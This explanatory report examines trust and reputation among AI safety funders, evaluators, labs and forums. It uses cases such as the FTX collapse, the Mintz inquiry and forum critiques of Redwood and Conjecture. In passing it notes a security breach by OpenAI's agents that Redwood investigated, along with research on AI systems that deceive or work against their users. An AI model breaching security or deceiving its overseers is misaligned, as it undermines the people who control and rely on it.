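# Trust and reputation between AI safety organisations: what erodes it and whether it can be repaired

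## The organisations, and what it means for them to trust each other

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. Much of the work falls to a few dozen charities, a small number of philanthropic funders, specialist testing organisations, and teams inside the companies that build the most capable models. These organisations have to trust one another. A funder rarely reruns a grantee's experiments, an evaluator tests whichever model a company chooses to provide, and a company that gives outsiders access to its systems relies on them to keep what they learn confidential. Since 2022 several of these relationships have broken down in public, and people in the field have argued about who was at fault and how to repair the damage.

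### Five kinds of organisation

AI safety grew up mostly outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values) grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and most academics dismissed it as fringe until quite recently. Its supporters built their own institutions instead. Some are research charities, such as Yudkowsky's institute, FAR.AI, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if the systems work against their users. Others are evaluators, which test AI models or examine a company's safety practices from outside. The best known are METR, which measures what the newest models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in them.

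Most of the charities depend on grants. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and draws most heavily on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy is a smaller funder with similar aims. The field also includes the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab employs safety researchers, who share many of the charities' worries about the technology their own employer is building.

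The remaining kind of organisation hosts the field's online forums. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of a community devoted to clear reasoning, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good using evidence and careful reasoning. It took up the risks of AI early, and much of the field's money and staff came from it. Researchers publish results on the two sites, critics post accusations there and the accused reply, so the hosts' rules shape most of the disputes between AI safety organisations. LessWrong has a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer reported that the forum's moderators do not consider professional work on alignment enough for membership, and that newcomers must first win "significant trust" from existing members.

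### Shared staff, money and buildings

People often move between these organisations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later took charge of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ajeya Cotra, listed among METR's technical staff, earlier wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known report on when powerful AI might arrive. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described his move from the field's main funder to a frontier lab, and mentioned that he had shown the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. There are family ties too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy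 and now works at Anthropic. It also noted that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, though nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco.

Some of these organisations also share buildings. Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley, hosts many research organisations across five floors of a downtown office block, and its staff support Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowship programmes as well as its own. Its interim chief executive previously worked at Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. London has a smaller equivalent, which opened in September 2023. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* named Apollo Research among the office's first residents and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, among the advisers. Open Philanthropy's grant page *London Initiative for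 Safe AI* (2025) records $1,647,005 towards the office's general costs.

Money ties the groups together even more closely. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to a count by Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own primary funder. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, which had just investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It also reported that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued at $112 billion at the offering price. Charities that assess Anthropic may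 therefore come to depend on donations from people it made rich. METR refuses donations from frontier lab employees for this kind of reason, although it uses free computing credits from the labs.

None of this is sinister in itself. Academics also marry each other and sit on each other's grant panels, and Transformer's sources mostly thought that people handled the tensions in good faith. Overlap also makes some trust easier to establish. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, told Transformer that an applicant he already knew was "just so much easier" to take on than a stranger he would have to vet. But outsiders don't know these people, and see only that those vouching for each other are friends.

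### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude that one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of that other party. Either can exist without the other, so most people may distrust a scrupulous evaluator or trust a fraud for years.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely used definition of trust in the study of organisations. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because it expects that party to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can check or control what the other does. In this sense, to trust another organisation is to be willing to rely on it when it could let you down and you cannot fully check what it does.

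By this definition, neither cooperation nor predictability proves trust. Two parties will cooperate without it if a contract or a powerful third party punishes deceit. As an example of predictability without trust, Mayer and colleagues described a manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His employees know how he will react, so they keep bad news from him.

An evaluator and a lab are each vulnerable to the other. The evaluator risks its reputation by relying on what the lab shows it, and the lab hands over commercial secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how one evaluator guards those secrets. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock questioning, METR labels every channel and document with one of six confidentiality levels, and only the researchers who work on a given model's evaluation may see what that model writes.

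An organisation's reputation is what others believe about it from its known past conduct. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, the economist Luís Cabral (2005) writes that people trust an agent when they expect it to *do* something, whereas an agent has a reputation when people believe it to *be* something. Barnes, METR's founder, has described wanting a reputation for abiding by whatever she signs, so that labs can trust her with confidential information. That is reasonable, but a reputation that helps an evaluator with labs can hurt it with the public, because an evaluator that keeps labs' secrets tells the public less.

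The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that more trust is the wrong goal, because trust is worth having only where it is well placed. Her example of badly placed trust is the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The practical aim for the field is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the untrustworthy, or, as O'Neill put it in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, to have trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". This is hard because an untrustworthy party has to hide the fact for its deception to work, and surveys of attitudes cannot solve that problem.

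By O'Neill's argument, an organisation that misled its partners has repaired the damage only if its conduct has changed, even if a good apology has already won back their trust. She proposed testing any system of accountability both on whether it makes performance more trustworthy and on whether it gives outsiders evidence they can use. An audit that no outsider can read may pass the first test without passing the second. Some trust is needed under any system of checks because, as O'Neill pointed out in a lecture hosted on a University of Cambridge site, guarantees are always incomplete and somebody must eventually trust whoever does the checking.

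### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues concluded that one party judges another trustworthy mainly on three grounds. They had reviewed more than 20 earlier accounts, one of which listed ten separate factors.

Ability is competence in a particular domain. Suppose a new evaluator, honest and well-meaning, tests whether a model could help write malicious software and reports that it could not. But the evaluator's staff did not know how to prompt the model well, and within a day a skilled user gets the model to produce dangerous code. The lab and the public then have good reason to discount the evaluator's next report on software, though perhaps not its work on other subjects.

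Benevolence is goodwill towards whoever is relying on you, apart from any benefit to yourself. For example, a charity might tell its funder, in confidence and before it has to, that its main project is failing. A benevolent funder would help it change course. A funder without that goodwill may use the admission as an excuse to stop the grant, without breaking any rule. If it does, its other grantees will keep their failures to themselves.

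Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Suppose a lab promises an evaluator three weeks with every new model before release. After a rival announces a launch, the lab cuts this to four days and publicly describes the testing as complete. The evaluator could then doubt the lab's next promise without doubting its competence or even its friendliness.

The phrase "finds acceptable" matters in AI safety. A company might consistently follow the principle that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do. A charity that thinks nobody should build it yet will still not credit the company with integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense. Some disputes over breaches of trust are actually about which principles are acceptable, and better record-keeping will not settle those.

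The three grounds vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can be enough to undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides gain experience of each other. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, so two observers may draw different conclusions from the same conduct. The distinction between the grounds also matters for repair, because experimenters who study apologies treat a lapse of competence and a lapse of honesty as separate problems.

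The model fits organisations imperfectly, because Mayer and colleagues built it for one individual who trusts another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise takes trust between persons as the standard case on which trust in institutions has to be modelled. Ability and integrity apply fairly well to organisations, which have skills and keep or break their policies. Goodwill is harder to apply because it belongs largely to particular people, and people in this field change jobs often. A charity that relied on the goodwill of a friend at a lab may lose it when the friend leaves.

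### Why a shared mission is not enough

Nearly all of these organisations say they want advanced AI to go safely, but that does not settle whether they can trust each other.

Safety organisations have to rely on trust partly because nobody can easily see whether safety work is any good. Cabral's simplest model shows why this matters. A seller can spend effort *e* to make a product that works, which is worth 1 to a buyer who cannot inspect it before paying. An honest seller earns 1 − *e* in every round, while a cheat earns 1 once and then nothing, because the buyers leave. Let δ, between 0 and 1, stand for how much the seller values the next round compared with this one. Honesty is then worth (1 − *e*)/(1 − δ) in total, which is more than the cheat's 1 whenever δ is greater than *e*, so a seller who cares enough about the future stays honest.

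Suppose a well-made product can still fail, with probability α. Buyers cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so they have to stop buying for a while after every failure. Otherwise the seller would lose nothing by cheating. The condition for honesty tightens to δ > *e*/(1 − α). With *e* at 0.5 and α at 0.4, the seller's required concern for the future rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. Cabral concludes that trust may be possible only if it is occasionally lost, even among honest parties. Safety research is probably in a worse position than Cabral's sellers, because when a model passes its tests and no disaster follows, the tests may have been sound or may have missed something that has not gone wrong yet.

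Scientists usually ease this problem with peer review, but AI safety researchers often skip it. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Labs also filter what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI researcher, whom Transformer did not name, said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. That is one person's account, but outsiders cannot inspect the papers a company decides not to publish.

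The groups also disagree about strategy, sometimes so strongly that each thinks the other is doing harm. They continue to dispute whether people who worry about AI should work at frontier labs at all, a question Carlsmith discussed in part of his farewell essay. They also disagree about research priorities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) "misguided", and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers associated with the company. His charge about influence is much harder to answer with data than his criticism of the science.

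Competition for money and staff also strains trust. The charities apply to the same few funders, and all the organisations recruit from the same small pool. Constellation's job advertisement *Site Operations Lead* says that dozens of people from its programmes have gone on to METR, Redwood Research, the three big labs and the government institutes. So a charity may lose its best researcher to a lab, and a public critic may be criticising a future employer.

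Finally, until recently no public body had the job of checking what a lab claimed about its own safety. Charity regulators look at accounts and governance, not at whether an experiment was sound. Outside evaluators did not fill the gap at first. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, without the formal access commitments it recommended for evaluators. Governments have since set up their own institutes, and METR now has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. For most of the period since 2022, however, an organisation that felt wronged could only complain privately, post on LessWrong or the EA Forum, or say nothing.

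### How the cases were chosen

The evidence comes from eight cases between 2022 and 2026. Each involves organisations or people who professed a common interest in safe AI, and each left enough of a public record to compare the parties' accounts. Several are quarrels or scandals. The selection also includes attempts at cooperation, such as the exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, because failures alone could not show what sustains trust. It is still biased towards conflict, because trustworthy conduct seldom makes news, as O'Neill remarked, and disputes that two organisations settled privately left no public record. The same questions apply to every case: what did the parties promise or assume, what happened, how did each side explain it, what did anyone do to repair the damage, and what could an outsider check afterwards? Where the facts are disputed, this report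 presents the accusation as an accusation and includes the response of the accused.

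## The collapse of FTX and the demand for a public account

For most of 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a major source of money for AI safety. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a celebrated example of "earning to give", the effective altruist practice of taking a lucrative job to donate the proceeds. In February 2022 his charitable foundation launched the Future Fund, which aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Future Fund*, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was the foundation's chief executive. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to start effective altruism, advised the fund without pay.

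The fund reported that it had made 262 grants and investments by June, worth about $132 million. Work on AI received 76 of them, worth about $20 million, and effective altruism groups received another $34 million. Most of the AI grants came through an experiment called regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars from which to recommend grants. Its staff typically approved a recommendation within 72 hours, after screening it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. The scheme was quick because the fund trusted these people to judge which projects around them were good.

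The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that they apologised in an open letter because the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Some grantees had taken jobs or begun projects expecting money that never came. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individuals among them change careers. Grantees who had already been paid worried that the bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, might demand the money back. Molly (2024) mentioned in *FTX Examiner Report* that Open Philanthropy's in-house lawyers put together guidance for the affected charities.

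Effective Ventures had both problems. It consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that were the legal home of about a dozen projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours, Longview Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some projects had spent FTX money before it arrived, so in practice they were using general funds that nobody had allotted to them. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, as much as they had received in total from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

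### What the movement's leaders had known

Beckstead and MacAskill were also trustees of Effective Ventures, and 80,000 Hours had featured Bankman-Fried on its website. After the collapse, people in the movement wanted to know what those who had vouched for him had heard about his character.

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024) is the fullest collection of these questions. It reports that Bankman-Fried had sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked there for about two months, and supplied at least a tenth of the money 80,000 Hours raised in its first six years. The post criticises EA leaders for barely mentioning these close ties in their public reflections.

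The more serious allegations are that MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and Beckstead were warned about Bankman-Fried's honesty. In 2018 co-founders of Alameda Research, the trading firm he started before FTX, tried to force him out. *Time* magazine later reported, citing four people with knowledge of the discussions, that one co-founder and others had given the three men these warnings. MacAskill has said that he heard of the dispute only afterwards, and that the complaints that reached him were about poor management and excessive risk. Karnofsky has acknowledged that he heard from unhappy former staff and saw reasons to worry about "low-integrity behavior". He said that he knew nothing that would have led him to expect what happened, and that some of it was regrettable in hindsight.

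*The New Yorker* reported that in July 2022 someone warned a private online group of the movement's leaders that a government body was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation could get much worse. A member of the group recalled that the message got little response. MacAskill told the magazine that he did not recall seeing it.

These press reports rely mostly on unnamed sources, and the people concerned dispute parts of them. Even *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* calls it very unlikely that any leader knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it. The critics were asking about the leaders' integrity, which includes how a leader responds when someone credible warns that a large donor lies to his colleagues. The leader can pass the warning on, look into it, or go on praising the donor in public.

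Rebecca Kagan saw the aftermath as a member of Effective Ventures' American board. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Kagan (2024) disclosed that she had resigned the year before over the conduct of the board and of the movement's leaders. She alleged that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and then shown no interest in reform or investigation. She asked for outsiders to carry out an inquiry and publish it. In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*, Bensinger (2024) made a similar request for a concrete description of what had happened. He did not want people to accept more blame than they deserved, and pointed out that many investors with money at stake had also missed the fraud.

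### The Mintz investigation

Shortly after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and finished in September 2023. In December, Effective Ventures announced in a single paragraph that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charities, including trustees and project leaders, had been aware of the criminal fraud.

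Halperin, who led the inquiry and had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years, confirmed the next day that the summary was accurate (Halperin, 2023). He added that three of Bankman-Fried's associates had testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud. That testimony is useful because it comes from outside Effective Ventures. The evidence favours the charities on the narrow question of whether they were complicit in the crime.

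Critics had mostly been asking a different question. Kagan described the investigation as narrow and concerned mainly with Effective Ventures' legal exposure. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said he had seen documents in which staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism called the investigation unhelpful for reflection and reform. Bensinger first described it as purely a check on legal risk, but after talking to someone involved in the response to the collapse, he corrected himself and guessed that it had been somewhat broader. He had to guess because Effective Ventures had published neither the lawyers' instructions nor their report. For the same reason, readers cannot tell whether Mintz asked about the 2018 warnings or, if it did, what it concluded. The investigation therefore did poorly on O'Neill's second test, whether a check gives outsiders evidence they can use.

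The British regulator, the Charity Commission, published considerably more. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the British charity's funds once FTX failed. But it also found that until October 2022 the charity had not required new trustees to disclose conflicts of interest and had given nobody formal training in handling them. Because Beckstead and MacAskill had roles at both the charity and FTX's foundation, it was sometimes unclear which they were acting for. The commission nevertheless found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict over the money the charity received. Both men resigned as trustees during the inquiry. The commission was examining one charity's assets and governance, so it had no reason to establish who had heard what about Bankman-Fried's honesty.

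### The case against saying more

*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) gives the longest defence of the silence. Zach Robinson became chief executive of Effective Ventures' American charity in January 2023, after the collapse, and later also ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. He admitted that the silence had made some people feel that leaders were ignoring them or hiding information.

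Much of his explanation is legal. Effective Ventures' lawyers repeatedly and strongly advised against public statements, because the estate's lawyers could use a careless sentence to extract more money. Any project that spoke freely exposed all the others to the same risk. So in November and December 2022, staff and board members needed central approval for anything they said publicly about FTX. Effective Ventures relaxed the rule substantially in February 2023. It has withheld the details of the Mintz findings because witnesses spoke in confidence and because publication could waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers out of court.

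This was a strong argument while the estate could still sue. It weakened after the settlement, and again when the Charity Commission closed its inquiry in May 2024. By October of that year Robinson was also arguing that a further investigation would not achieve its aims. An inquiry into who knew what would be quite different from one into how the movement's systems had let mistakes through. Sceptics would not believe an investigator from within the movement, while an outsider would struggle to understand it. The people with new information had little reason to talk unless promised anonymity, and anonymous findings would not convince anyone that the inquiry had been thorough. Mintz's fees and related legal work had already cost more than $750,000.

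To address the confidentiality problem, Bensinger proposed that investigators share some facts privately and publish the main events with enough detail removed to protect the innocent. That seems feasible, and the Charity Commission did roughly this on a smaller scale, but the approach would not have made reluctant witnesses talk.

Commenters under Kagan's post also disagreed about whether the answers would be worth having. One wrote that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so studying how well leaders had responded to them would teach little, and that it would be better to study financial controls directly. Habryka replied that the movement still relied on rumours, and that a case study of how they had failed might persuade people to build something better. The first commenter has a good case if the aim is to catch the next fraud. But someone deciding whether to rely on a particular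 leader again needs to know how that leader treated a warning about a useful donor, which a study of financial controls would not show.

Effective Ventures made substantial changes after FTX collapsed. It hired chief executives for both charities, which their boards had previously run, and strengthened its finance and legal teams. It also introduced background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and revised its policies on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest. Everyone who was on the boards at the time has since left. The boards also decided to make the projects independent and close Effective Ventures itself, so that a scandal at one project would no longer endanger the others.

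Robinson thought the new donor checks would probably still have missed the fraud at FTX, which would have taken expert financial audits to find. The board turnover is harder to interpret. In the *Washington Post* he had presented it as part of institutional reform, but critics objected that Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking. In his later essay he gave several reasons for departures, including disagreement with the leadership, burnout and members' inability to take part in FTX business. The reforms repaired weak controls of the kind the regulator had identified, but left open whether the allegations about ignored warnings were true.

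### One large funder left

A proper investigation would have needed funding, and after FTX collapsed only one funder of comparable size remained. A commenter on *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, who had worked on a project about reforming the movement, pointed out that hardly any money for such an inquiry existed outside Open Philanthropy. The commenter also doubted that any group outside FTX had spent even $60,000 investigating Bankman-Fried's company, or that anyone had spent that much investigating Dustin Moskovitz. This suggests that the movement still wasn't examining its major donors after FTX collapsed, though it implies no suspicion of Moskovitz.

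Another contributor to that discussion calculated that Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks team had supplied 80% of the Centre for Effective Altruism's budget in 2023. The centre runs the EA Forum, so Open Philanthropy largely paid for the site where people were arguing about the funder's influence.

The risks of this dependence became plainer in June 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give most of their money, announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It apologised to the grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news on the EA Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) and apologised too. One reader commented that Moskovitz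 gave more to the reader's own favourite causes than anyone else on the planet, and would continue to do so.

A small share of a large donor's budget can be most of a recipient's. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …* described the effect on Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that funding had supported much of Rethink Priorities' recent work. Another foundation agreed to sustain the insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The contributor was not sure, but suspected that the organisation had also lost funding for research on digital sentience because of the change.

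Habryka thought the announcement misleading. In an online discussion he claimed that Open Philanthropy had in effect ruled out certain people and associations, however good their other work was, and that his own organisation could no longer get its funding. He said that nobody told grantees to avoid controversy, but that those who failed to take the hint received less and less money. He thought grantees could by then safely criticise OpenAI, and could mix criticism of Anthropic with praise, but that it was somewhat risky to say Anthropic was harming the world and ought to stop. A second critic in the same discussion, who disagreed with Habryka about much else, described a culture of checking with others before speaking, in which people faced more criticism for acting than for doing nothing.

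According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, Habryka argued that since about mid-2023 an Open Philanthropy grant had needed to pose an *obviously* low risk to the funder's reputation, and Open Philanthropy replied in writing but declined to join the recorded conversation. A commenter in the earlier discussion gave a more innocent explanation, that Open Philanthropy had only two staff making technical AI safety grants and did not fund much of that work, because the field was small and had few exciting projects. Even the second critic credited Open Philanthropy with building the field and sometimes stopping people from doing harm.

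Habryka's account deserves some weight because he has dealt with the funder directly, but he also lost its support, which is a reason for caution. Self-censorship is hard to document because the evidence is what people did not write. Bensinger's informant about the FTX response did not want to be named, but people want anonymity for many reasons. A better test would compare grant renewal rates for outspoken grantees and similar but quieter ones, but only the funder has those records. Some organisations have avoided the problem by not taking the funder's money. Habryka said that METR and the Alignment Research Center had mostly done so to limit conflicts of interest, and that they had taken up much of the other available funding as a result.

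Open Philanthropy has since tried to rely less on the couple who founded Good Ventures. *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* explained that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders intended, and that Open Philanthropy had begun working with other donors on a large scale. It directed more than $100 million from those donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, the year it became Coefficient Giving and opened its programmes to several donors at once. However, two of the largest joint funds are for reducing lead exposure and for economic growth, which give an AI safety charity little more independence. Such a charity still has more to lose by offending Coefficient Giving than by offending any other funder.

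## Criticism published on the forums: Redwood, Conjecture and Nonlinear

In 2023, while the movement's leaders were still saying little about FTX, other people published long criticisms of individual AI safety organisations. Two of these efforts took nearly opposite approaches to the right of reply, meaning the chance for a criticised party to see the claims and answer them before publication. A group calling itself Omega sent drafts of its critiques to Redwood Research and to Conjecture, a London start-up, before posting them. Ben Pace of Lightcone investigated a small charity called Nonlinear for about six months, then refused to wait another week for the charity's evidence before publishing.

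### Omega's critique of Redwood

Omega's series, *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, examined organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. It began with Redwood at the end of March 2023, after Redwood had read a draft and given corrections.

Omega counted just over $21 million in funding for Redwood since it started in 2021, about a third of it for Constellation, the shared office that Redwood then ran. Omega thought the rest had paid for too little research. It admired Redwood's best paper but considered it no more impressive than work by two independent researchers or two doctoral students. It also complained that Redwood employed few experienced machine learning researchers and left much of its work unpublished.

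Omega's main example was a project on adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on those failures. Redwood wanted a language model that would never continue a text with somebody getting injured. In September 2022, its staff admitted that they had fallen well short and could still find failures by sampling at random. Omega called this unsurprising because hundreds of researchers had struggled with easier versions of the problem for almost a decade, and argued that a better literature review might have saved considerable time and money.

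Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious failure can look obvious in hindsight, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects for the same reason. He defended Redwood's choice of problem and blamed its execution. But he partly confirmed the charge by attributing some of the slow progress to unfamiliarity with earlier research. Omega agreed that the problem had been worth choosing and revised the passage. It added that Steinhardt's defence of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, had changed some contributors' views of Shlegeris as a researcher.

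The critique also described Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy, its main funder. A co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in the office Redwood ran. Omega suspected that poorly controlled conflicts of interest had helped Redwood raise so much money as a young organisation. One commenter replied that funders often take board seats, and that FTX's investors had been criticised for not doing so. That is a fair defence of the board seat, but it does not address the marriage or the shared office.

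Outsiders could check much less of what Omega wrote about working conditions. It left out details to protect its sources. It alleged that Redwood's managers had dismissed people with little warning, sometimes after a personal difficulty had made them less productive, and that some trial periods had lasted for months. Redwood told Omega privately that it disagreed that its leaders gave work culture a low priority. Omega had also heard that Redwood was already changing its practice and would give people two months' notice or feedback instead of dismissing them abruptly.

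*Critiques of Redwood Research*, a notice about the post on LessWrong, directed readers to a comment by Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, and to the organisation's anonymous feedback form. It included a complaint from a sympathetic reader who had spoken to current and former staff. The reader thought Omega had identified real problems but found it hard to know what anyone should do about them.

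Redwood's review of the draft missed some errors. Omega had written that Redwood's funding was much higher than that of any other non-profit lab Open Philanthropy supported. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million from the same funder while it was still a non-profit. A criticised organisation can correct claims about itself, but it has no particular reason to notice a mistake about another organisation's grant. Omega rewrote the comparison and explained why it considered OpenAI a poor match. It also removed an allegation about Constellation because the contributor who had supplied it said the incident happened elsewhere. Omega told a reader that it regretted not showing the final version to reviewers outside Redwood and planned to do so for later posts.

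### Conjecture's reply

For its June 2023 critique of Conjecture, Omega asked for comments from Conjecture and from experienced researchers at several organisations. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded Conjecture as a company in late 2021 and had raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. Omega judged that all of Conjecture's published research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper. It also thought that Conjecture had hired too quickly and had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. The founders held most of the votes, so Omega suggested a mechanism to pass control to an independent board once the company's value crossed a threshold.

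Omega's most serious allegation was that Leahy told people whatever they would find most compelling. One researcher recalled him saying he would tell investors that the company was very interested in products, although its main focus was safety. Omega also alleged that Conjecture had exaggerated its standing in the field to government officials, but gave no details because its sources had asked for confidentiality. It recommended most other AI safety organisations above Conjecture as places to work, and advised funders not to support the company until it had dealt with these concerns.

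Conjecture's executives called the draft a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. They objected that it hid the details of private conversations, criticised strategies they had abandoned, and presented mistakes that Leahy had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already written this. They also alleged a breach of confidence, claiming that most of the material came from discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund's team and about 15 of its regrantors. They thought a disagreement about strategy had turned into an attack on their reputation because they had criticised effective altruists for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic.

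Omega printed this reply in full beneath the critique. It also made the critique's tone more neutral and stated more clearly that Leahy had admitted to an inflated claim he made as a student about reproducing an OpenAI model. Omega denied that the critique rested on the 2022 discussions and said that more than 90% of it was based on public information and Omega's own impressions. It still removed a reference to one conversation and some figures on Conjecture's growth plans. It refused Conjecture's request to rewrite the piece as questions and answers. After publication, it revised its career advice to specify who might do well at the company. Omega also conceded that it should have been more explicit about the limited research record of Conjecture's staff, which was partly why it was sceptical.

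Conjecture saw the draft, got some changes made, and had its reply published where readers could compare it with the criticism. But its right of reply was much less useful against the accusation about government officials, because Omega would not say what had happened, when, or to whom. Omega acknowledged that Conjecture could do very little to answer it.

Readers also argued about how much evidence a critic needs before advising people not to work somewhere. One commenter thought the standard should be extremely high, because inexperienced job-seekers would take the advice at face value. Another replied that nobody demands evidence from people who publicly praise an employer, and that holding criticism to a higher standard than praise would give job-seekers a distorted view. The first commenter was persuaded, and concluded that Omega's advice had been appropriate but could have been worded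 better.

### Anonymous critics

Omega's contributors would have preferred to sign their work but believed that doing so would be "professionally unwise", according to *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*. They described one of their technical researchers as senior and the other as junior, and told readers not to assume that they were completely unbiased or had nothing to gain. Their caution is understandable in a field with one dominant funder and few employers. But because they were anonymous, readers could not tell whether a contributor had once been turned down by Redwood or was working for a rival.

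*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects, but objected to anonymous authors suggesting that an organisation stop hiring and fundraising until it has answered them. It called this an obvious opening for abuse. It appealed to a "right to face one's accuser" and called for Omega to disclose its funding and conflicts of interest. Omega could have disclosed some of this without giving names, for instance by stating whether any contributor competed with Redwood for grants, though in such a small field even that might have identified somebody.

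The exchange was also hard on the critics, despite their anonymity. In *Omega's Shortform*, Omega regretted not having explained why it was writing the series, and its non-technical author described how hard it was to read comments that seemed to accuse the group of deceit. A commenter whom Omega addressed as Oli, apparently Habryka, strongly disagreed with both critiques but wanted more people to scrutinise organisations and prominent individuals after FTX, and offered to help with future posts. Another reader doubted that the average forum user could judge the personal allegations about Conjecture.

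### Pace's investigation of Nonlinear

Pace's investigation began in early 2023, when two of Nonlinear's three core staff, Kat Woods and Drew Spartz, applied to visit a shared workspace he managed for Lightcone. The references Woods gave were positive, but someone else told Pace that former employees felt exploited and were afraid to come forward. He let the visit go ahead because he thought people could easily abuse a system in which vague anonymous reports were enough to ban someone.

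On the first day of the visit, another person gave Pace a similar warning. When he raised the matter with Woods, she told him repeatedly not to trust one of the former employees. By his account, she also said she expected an arrangement with her staff that neither side would speak badly of the other. Pace opposed that on principle and kept investigating.

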